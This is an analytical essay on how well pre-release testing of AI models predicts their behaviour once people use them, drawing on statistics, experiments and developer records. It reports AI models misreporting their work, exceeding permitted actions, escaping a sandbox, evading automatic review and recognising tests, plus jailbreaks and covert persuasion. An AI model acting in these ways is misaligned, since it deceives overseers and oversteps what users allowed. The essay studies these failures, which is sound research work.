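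Developers also publish most social impact evaluations of their own models at release. Of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 87% came out then and 13% later. The later results tended to be fuller, but they came too late for many customers. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared about a year and a half after the model became available through its API.

These cases show that release is a point of control, but not that researchers choose their subjects for that reason. A company may publish at release simply because journalists and customers are paying attention then.

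### Which explanations fit the evidence

Comparing universities with companies is a reasonable way to test these explanations. Universities don't sell chatbots and have little reason to fear customers' lawsuits, yet by Strauss and colleagues' count they neglect the high-risk subjects nearly as much as companies do. Commercial motives therefore can't explain much of the universities' neglect. Lack of access to data can, and it is the best supported of the explanations because nobody disputes that the companies hold the data.

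Lack of access to usage logs can't explain the companies' own record, since they have the logs. Some of them study their logs but publish little, and commercial motives are a more plausible explanation for this. The support for that explanation is weaker, though, and consists of a handful of interviews, the fall in reporting on energy use, and an untested argument about liability. Concern about catastrophe clearly shaped the frameworks, but its influence on research in general is still a guess, as is the influence of leverage on what people choose to study.

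The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If outsiders lack data, giving them access would help a good deal. If companies are avoiding bad news, they will probably resist giving access, and a voluntary scheme will attract mainly those with the least to hide.

### The case for putting pre-release work first

The emphasis on work before release may also be correct. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen that spreads from person to person, monitoring might reveal this only after someone had the instructions. Developers can learn from incidents when each one is small enough to recover from, such as a wrong refund or an offensive reply, but they can't safely rely on this when an incident could start a pandemic.

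The argument is stronger still for open-weight models, because their developers lose nearly all control at release. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computer, remove its safeguards and train it further. The developer receives no telemetry and cannot recall the copies. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* describes OpenAI postponing such a model to run extra safety tests, because it could not take the weights back after release.

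Improving the model itself also helps people whom later fixes don't reach. Firms using the API did not automatically get Anthropic's system-prompt fix for child safety, but they would have if the model had learned the better behaviour in training.

Some harm happens before a model is released. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Because the model had no customers, monitoring customer use would not have helped.

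GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, is a recent example of a test changing a company's plans. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026) reported these details from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* for the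 *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) added that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour.

Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and the company gave up a launch that was at most weeks away, so no customer lost any files. A monitoring programme would be unlikely to achieve the same result with so little loss.

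The case is limited as evidence. Zeff called it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety, so a bad result may not usually have this effect. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI. The company announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over the abuse of its models. Nobody can know how much harm the model would have done if released.

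### Why testing first does not settle what comes after

The argument from irreversible harm justifies doing some work before release, but not neglecting risks that appear later. A recruiting assistant that marks down foreign-sounding names harms many people a little at a time, and its owner can correct it once somebody notices. Such harm is much better handled by monitoring a model after release than by blocking it.

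The argument also leaves open how to divide staff between work before release and work after it. Suppose a company has 100 people testing a model before release and two studying what happens afterwards. Someone who agrees that biological weapons matter far more than biased recruiting could still think the next person should join the two, because the first few people on a neglected problem often find the most.

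A developer that runs a model on its own servers still has control after release. It can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Approving customers one at a time, as the US government wanted for GPT-5.6, would give officials a say after the first customers had started using it. Open-weight models are the exception, but reports of harm can still inform the decision on whether to publish the next one.

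People who care only about preventing catastrophes also need evidence from monitoring models in use, because tests may miss the worst risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

### Where training shapes behaviour in use

A good deal of what goes wrong in use begins in training, though much of the debate treats alignment and deployment as competing concerns. Flattery is the clearest example. In a common form of alignment training, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister is then affected by a choice the developer made months earlier.

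Strauss and colleagues complain that alignment research has overlooked side effects such as flattery. If they're right, the remedy includes better alignment research. A deployer can write "do not flatter the user" in its instructions, but it can't retrain the model unless the developer allows it. The same applies to bias that comes from alignment training, as in the work on African American English that Silva lists.

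GPT-6.1 Astra is another example. Before any customer used it, alignment tests caught it misreporting what it had done and going further than its user asked. These problems, which stopped its release, had little to do with weapons but would have caused trouble in ordinary office work.

Developers also need information about how their models behave after release, because they can train away only the habits they know about. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies already revise their models in response to users' feedback. A complaint that a chatbot always takes the user's side, for example, is evidence about the product and can also inform the next round of alignment training.

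Alignment research and work on the risks that appear after release still compete for staff and computing power. Training also cannot prevent some failures, such as when a chatbot takes a wrong answer from an outdated web page.

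## What testing before release cannot establish

Testing shows how a model responded to certain inputs, in a certain set-up, a certain number of times. Predicting behaviour in use from those results requires four assumptions. The tests must cover every failure that matters (coverage), and their inputs must resemble real ones (representativeness). People must keep using the system as they did when the tests were written (adaptation), and testers must be able to recognise harm from the output alone (context). Rare failures raise a statistical problem that would remain even if all four assumptions held.

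### Coverage, representativeness and adaptation

Testers mostly find the failures they look for. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the company was not tracking this behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI staff, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this as the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT across four releases. So gaps in test coverage are not necessarily frequent, at least among failures common enough for a developer to notice.

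A test can also miss variants of the behaviour it checks for. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Ways to misuse a model are particularly hard to list in advance, because what it can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the software around it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not list them systematically.

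Test results often don't represent ordinary use, because testers choose difficult inputs on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, since most ordinary conversations contain none, but they predict failure rates poorly and sometimes get even the direction of change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of bad answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues found that it fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in ChatGPT. For extremism, the benchmark found no failures in either model, while the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000, though these rates rest on few cases.

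Models can also often tell tests from real use, so OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by having new models respond to users' past conversations.

Even a perfect sample of today's conversations goes out of date, because users discover what a model is good at and give it harder jobs, and attackers rewrite the requests that failed. A trial with a small group of users helps, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it does not capture changes over time. OpenAI tested Astra against automated attackers that adjusted their approach after each answer, and it counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt. Even a test like this can't cover thousands of people trading methods for months after launch.

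### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about safety cannot be answered until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text contains nothing malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the fraudster has no reason to give the model. The model therefore can't distinguish this request from an honest one, and the only sure way to stop it writing phishing emails is to stop it writing any emails. A tester who reads the output can't distinguish them either.

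Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked websites, for example. They also think testers should find out what new abilities a model gives attackers, rather than ask whether anyone could misuse it, because the answer to that is always yes. They think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse. They also accept that some output, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that training models to refuse to produce it is important.

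Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way don't help. The best case for this view is that some abilities and tendencies belong to the model and carry over to the products built on it. If a model flatters people, a tutoring app and a legal research tool built on it may both do the same. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can affect every application that depends on it.

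There is some direct evidence that models' tendencies in testing carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with much older ChatGPT models. The results predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. That is a modest success, and both sets of conversations came from general chatbots. Predicting how a model would behave in a recruiter's or a hospital's system would be harder.

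Part of the essay is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on making pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. Anthropic has since concluded that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help with biological weapons. Such an ability is a property of the model, so a developer can test for it without knowing who the customers will be. Agents also have more context than the chatbots of 2024 did. If an agent builds the fake login page as well as writing the email, its context includes the malicious part of the task, although a careful fraudster could divide the work between two accounts.

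The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The value of testing a model alone depends on whether the harm follows from what the model can do or from what someone does with an ordinary output. Such tests are informative about help with weapons, much less informative about phishing, and only partly informative about a recruiting assistant, where both the model's tendencies and the recruiter's instructions affect the result.

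### What a clean result rules out

Even if a developer's tests were a random sample of real conversations, they could still miss failures because so many more conversations take place after release. Jones and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from unrepresentative tests. They note that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

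If each conversation independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* test conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value where all *n* tests would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

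Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

The table applies the rule to a chatbot assumed to have 100 million conversations a day. The last column gives the chance that the tests would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

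| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 300,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 | under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 300 | practically zero |

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer still can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. Larger samples help, but they can still miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A million simulated conversations would probably miss it, but it would happen about ten times a day in a system that handles 100 million conversations daily.

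The figures in the third column are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations to be cautious may lead to worse decisions. The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. One model in the paper produced gibberish 6% of the time, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14% of the time. The apparent gap between the two models depends partly on whether gibberish counts as a safety failure.

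The rule also assumes that testers draw a fresh conversation each time. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that passes once may fail later. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three attempts, and a small number of prompts caused most of the failures. By the exact formula, however, three passes are compatible with a prompt that fails 63% of the time.

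A test sample can be too small to show whether safety training worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small model to check passwords and similar secrets without revealing anything through the time the check takes. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and retrained models usually both had no failures. It took a few hundred thousand attempts in total to establish that the training had helped.

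They write that "zero is not a rate." One of their examples of brute-force counting is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra tried to get round an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some methods can estimate rare failure rates from fewer samples than direct counting needs. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model and continue in the same direction, past the original model, until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate at that point and use it to calculate the rates for the original and retrained models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and about 1,000 graded attempts were enough for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language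 Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

These methods considerably weaken the statistical objection, since the 3/*n* bound applies only to plain counting. But they all require someone to define the failure first, so they don't help find failures nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test. Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next word, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

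### Differences between groups and slow effects

Comparing two failure rates takes many more tests than noticing that failures happen. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits 1% of the time, 300 representative tests have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If the rate is 1% for native English speakers and 1.5% for everyone else, then by the standard formula a tester needs about 7,700 conversations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were ten times lower, the tester would need about ten times as many conversations.

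Worse advice is harder to detect when it affects a small group. If that group is 2% of users, a random sample would need roughly 235,000 conversations to include enough of them. Testers need far fewer if they write matched inputs, such as the same CV under two names. But they then have to decide which groups and situations to include, and may miss problems in those they leave out.

To detect slow effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, testers have to follow people over time; running more prompts doesn't help. If one regular user in 1,000 became dependent within three months, a developer would have to follow 3,000 users over that period to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It would also need a comparison group, because some people become lonelier or more withdrawn without a chatbot. Few companies would hold back a finished model for that long. Bengio and colleagues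 found little long-term research on sustained chatbot use.

Single answers can contain warning signs of dependence, but these are also hard to predict. Williams and colleagues forecast that 11 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers would break OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance, but the rate measured after release was 32 in 100,000. Both figures count answers, so neither measures how many people became dependent.

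### What tests before release establish well

Testers need only one success to prove that a model has an ability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-protected system. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating for hacking before release, in time to tighten security. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool.

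Tests are also good for comparing versions, because both models face the same inputs. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A hundred cases would be enough to establish that difference, but no failures in 100 cases would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. The comparison holds for those tasks, but the violent wrongdoing example is a reason not to assume that every improvement on a test will carry over to use.

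Some failures are much better found by testing before release than discovered afterwards. OpenAI tests how its models respond to users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm, so it can find weaknesses without a teenager having to receive a bad answer. It also reruns attacks that worked in earlier rounds of testing, to check that its defences still hold. Failures that people discover in use can also be turned into tests.

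## Experiments that compare test results with use by people

Researchers can measure how test results differ from behaviour in use by running the same system under both conditions. Several have done so recently, mostly by adding one thing that ordinary tests leave out, such as a human user, another language or a team of other agents. The systems usually did worse with the addition. In one study of persuasion, though, a widely feared effect nearly disappeared when people used the chatbot as they liked.

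### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

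The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The team also gave each chatbot the full scenarios without a human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
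|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, and most people in every group chose the wrong one.

Some of the loss came from people leaving out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. But more of it came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, so participants could barely pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms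 of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did little to predict how poorly people would do when using the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored under 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from people. This is a problem for Anthropic and other developers that test with simulated users.

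The participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25, so some may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users. A developer could also use their method before launch, so the study is evidence against testing a model without people, not against testing before release.

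### Models trained to sound warm

Many companies want their chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

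The paper's main figure is a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages are lower. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so even a 7.4-point rise was substantial.

Models trained on the same conversations with "cold" rewrites, which were direct and emotionally neutral, did about as well as the original models or better. This makes warmth a much more likely cause of the increase in errors than fine-tuning in general. Instructing a model to be warm through its system prompt also increased errors, but less consistently.

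Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that standard testing may miss the problem. This is true of those three tests, but the questions on which errors rose also came from popular benchmarks, so a developer who reran the medical one after the change would have seen the rise. The danger is greater when a small company building a companion app changes only the tone and sees no reason to test factual accuracy again.

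No people used the warm models in these tests, and the researchers themselves added the sad remarks to the questions. Large developers also use more elaborate training, which might reduce or avoid the effect.

### The same medical question in Hausa

Clinics with poor internet access may run a small model on their own computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, two of them adapted for medicine, and one frontier model. They wrote twelve questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which normally lasts six months.

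Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. The frontier model's average fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

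An average near zero can come from different failures. One of the medical models returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and a general one sometimes answered in Swahili. Users would notice those failures, but they might act on a fluent answer that was wrong. The share of harmful answers in Hausa is uncertain because the two raters often disagreed about harm. In the first count, it was 38%, compared with 5% in English. After the team settled on a definition of harm, the Hausa figure was 25%.

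Gabriel and colleagues blame the small models rather than the language, because the frontier model did well in Hausa. The evidence for that is weak, since only eight of the 128 answers came from the frontier model, and the published averages suggest that all eight were about tuberculosis. The fall among the five small models is much better supported, though it too comes from only 60 answers in each language.

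Such unequal performance between languages is a form of bias, but many multilingual safety tests would miss it because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests. They don't measure whether someone who asks how to treat a child with malaria gets a correct answer.

### Agents that work in teams

Developers usually test an agent by itself, but companies increasingly have several work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same jobs. Each coder wrote one part of a program, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

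In one job, the program had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. In the other, a news recommender had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and those goals also conflicted. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The team ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

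| Model | Sepsis: team's safety score compared with a single agent's | News: the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

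Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model makes a safer team, or that a team that did well on one job will do well on another.

On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Each coder tended to stick to its own part. Across the models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team, and the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. On the news job, this explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

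Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable fix, which involved no retraining, was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they designed the jobs to force a choice between safety and money. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less, which was one of its goals. The gap shows that teams chose differently from single agents, which is a failure only if the single agent's choice was better. Most people would probably agree that it was better when a missed case means a death.

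### Covert and open persuasion

A test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is in use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, arranged nearly 19,000 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But the subject of an arranged conversation is set in advance, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may never mention politics.

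In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

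The table gives the average shift in the direction the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that touched on it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%.

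Low exposure can't be the whole explanation. Even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who were exposed, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert chatbot made its case only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and such remarks seem to persuade few people.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it. But in a separate trial on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later, so persuasion can last when people discuss a subject at length.

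The main experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, and its participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. A less discreet company might persuade more people, at a greater risk of being caught. The result also doesn't cover openly persuasive chatbots, such as those a campaign or charity might use to contact voters or donors. Still, it fits the broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that studies show AI to be extremely persuasive, but there is no sign yet of comparable effects in the world.

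### Loneliness and reliance on chatbots

The evidence on emotional reliance is more mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions in their experiments. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which people were randomly assigned to give up AI for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, but the difference was small (coefficient of −0.099, p = 0.028).

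The participants stopped using AI for work and entertainment as well as for company, so the study doesn't isolate emotional reliance. They also knew how long they had to abstain, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, which assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

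These results are compatible, since three weeks with an assigned companion may have no effect on most people, while those who already use AI heavily may benefit a little from a break. Neither trial was long enough to detect dependence that develops over many months.

Longer studies exist, but they do not assign people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters, and followed up after about a year. Sustained companionship with a chatbot was associated with less human contact and lower well-being. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers could correct for this only statistically. Some people may also have turned to the chatbot because their social lives were already getting worse. The evidence is therefore weakest for the slow effects that cause the most concern, because few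 people would let a researcher decide whether they have an AI companion for a year.

### When tested and untested behaviour differ

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be one reason test results differ from behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe it as increasingly common. To measure its effect on behaviour, researchers need to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test. Counting how often a model's output calls a scenario artificial doesn't measure this effect, because the model may behave the same way regardless.

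The results of the experiments on medicine, warmth, language and teams can all be explained without evaluation awareness. Much of the loss in Bean and colleagues' study happened after the chatbot had given a relevant answer. The warm models, the Hausa speakers' models and the teams of agents all faced recognisable test questions in both conditions. A difference between tested and untested behaviour is therefore not in itself evidence that a model noticed the test, let alone that it was hiding something.

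Two tests of the same behaviour can give different results. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied twelve model configurations on nine tests of behaviour such as flattery, cheating and lying under pressure. They generated new scenarios from a description of each test and measured the models again. The new results poorly predicted the situations in which a model had misbehaved in the original test. The average correlation was 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

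Asking the models how they would behave was even less useful, with a correlation of 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. The best predictor was how other models had behaved in the same original situations, with a correlation of 0.53. So much of what these tests measure seems to depend on the details of the situation, which is a reason to test a system in the setting where people will use it.

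If behaviour differs between a test and use, the developer shouldn't present the test score as a forecast. The test can still be useful, since it showed that the medical models had knowledge of the relevant conditions, which good advice requires. Developers might also close much of the gap without retraining the model, for example by having a chatbot ask patients about missing symptoms or by making one agent in a team responsible for safety.

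### How often failures happen

Experimenters decide how often the risky situation occurs, so they can't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Every participant in Bean and colleagues' study had a medical problem to solve, and every sepsis program had to meet two incompatible goals. Only Velez and colleagues let the subject come up in people's own conversations, but they still had to add prompts to the home page to reach 60% of the covert group.

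The number of extra wrong answers in use depends on how often people mention feeling sad when they ask a factual question. In the tests, training models to be warm raised the error rate on such questions by 11.9 percentage points. If one factual question in 1,000 comes with such a remark, that would mean about 12 extra wrong answers per 100,000 factual questions. If one in 20 does, it would mean about 600. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if people seldom combine personal disclosures with factual questions. Finding out how often they do requires records of real conversations.

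## What developers' own records of use show

Only the companies that run the large chatbots have enough real conversations to measure how often something goes wrong. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February. Staff can read only a tiny fraction of the conversations, so developers sample them and have other AI models do most of the reading.

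### How conversations become statistics

To study ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues picked users' messages at random and kept each conversation up to that point. Using conversations that users had complained about or a filter had flagged would have overstated the rate of problems, as difficult test prompts do.

Software then removes account details and other identifying information, and a language model grades what remains against written definitions. In this study, GPT-5 checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech, help with crime and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

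A grader with fixed definitions can't find problems that nobody has defined. Anthropic looks for those with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). A model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model then summarises each group, so analysts can study the summaries without reading the chats. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the tool leaves out private details automatically. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched.

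OpenAI has also used users' reactions to look for unknown problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT was the cause. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. A grader who saw only the code might have approved it, because the mistake became obvious only when the user came back to complain. But a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss flattery and other failures that people enjoy.

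People still have to check the AI graders. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude and compared a model's ratings with human ones on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Most readers will remember the number of severe cases, but this measure is generous because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

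People also read real conversations to help improve models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose, and that some contained sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the contractors see anonymised conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Software can easily remove an account name but may leave in identifying details, such as those in a story about a divorce in a small town.

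### Forecasting how a new model will behave

OpenAI also uses old conversations to predict what a new model will do. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. They used graders to measure the share of new replies with a given fault, and took that share as their forecast of how often the fault would occur after release. Once the model was in use, they ran the same graders on its real answers and compared the two figures.

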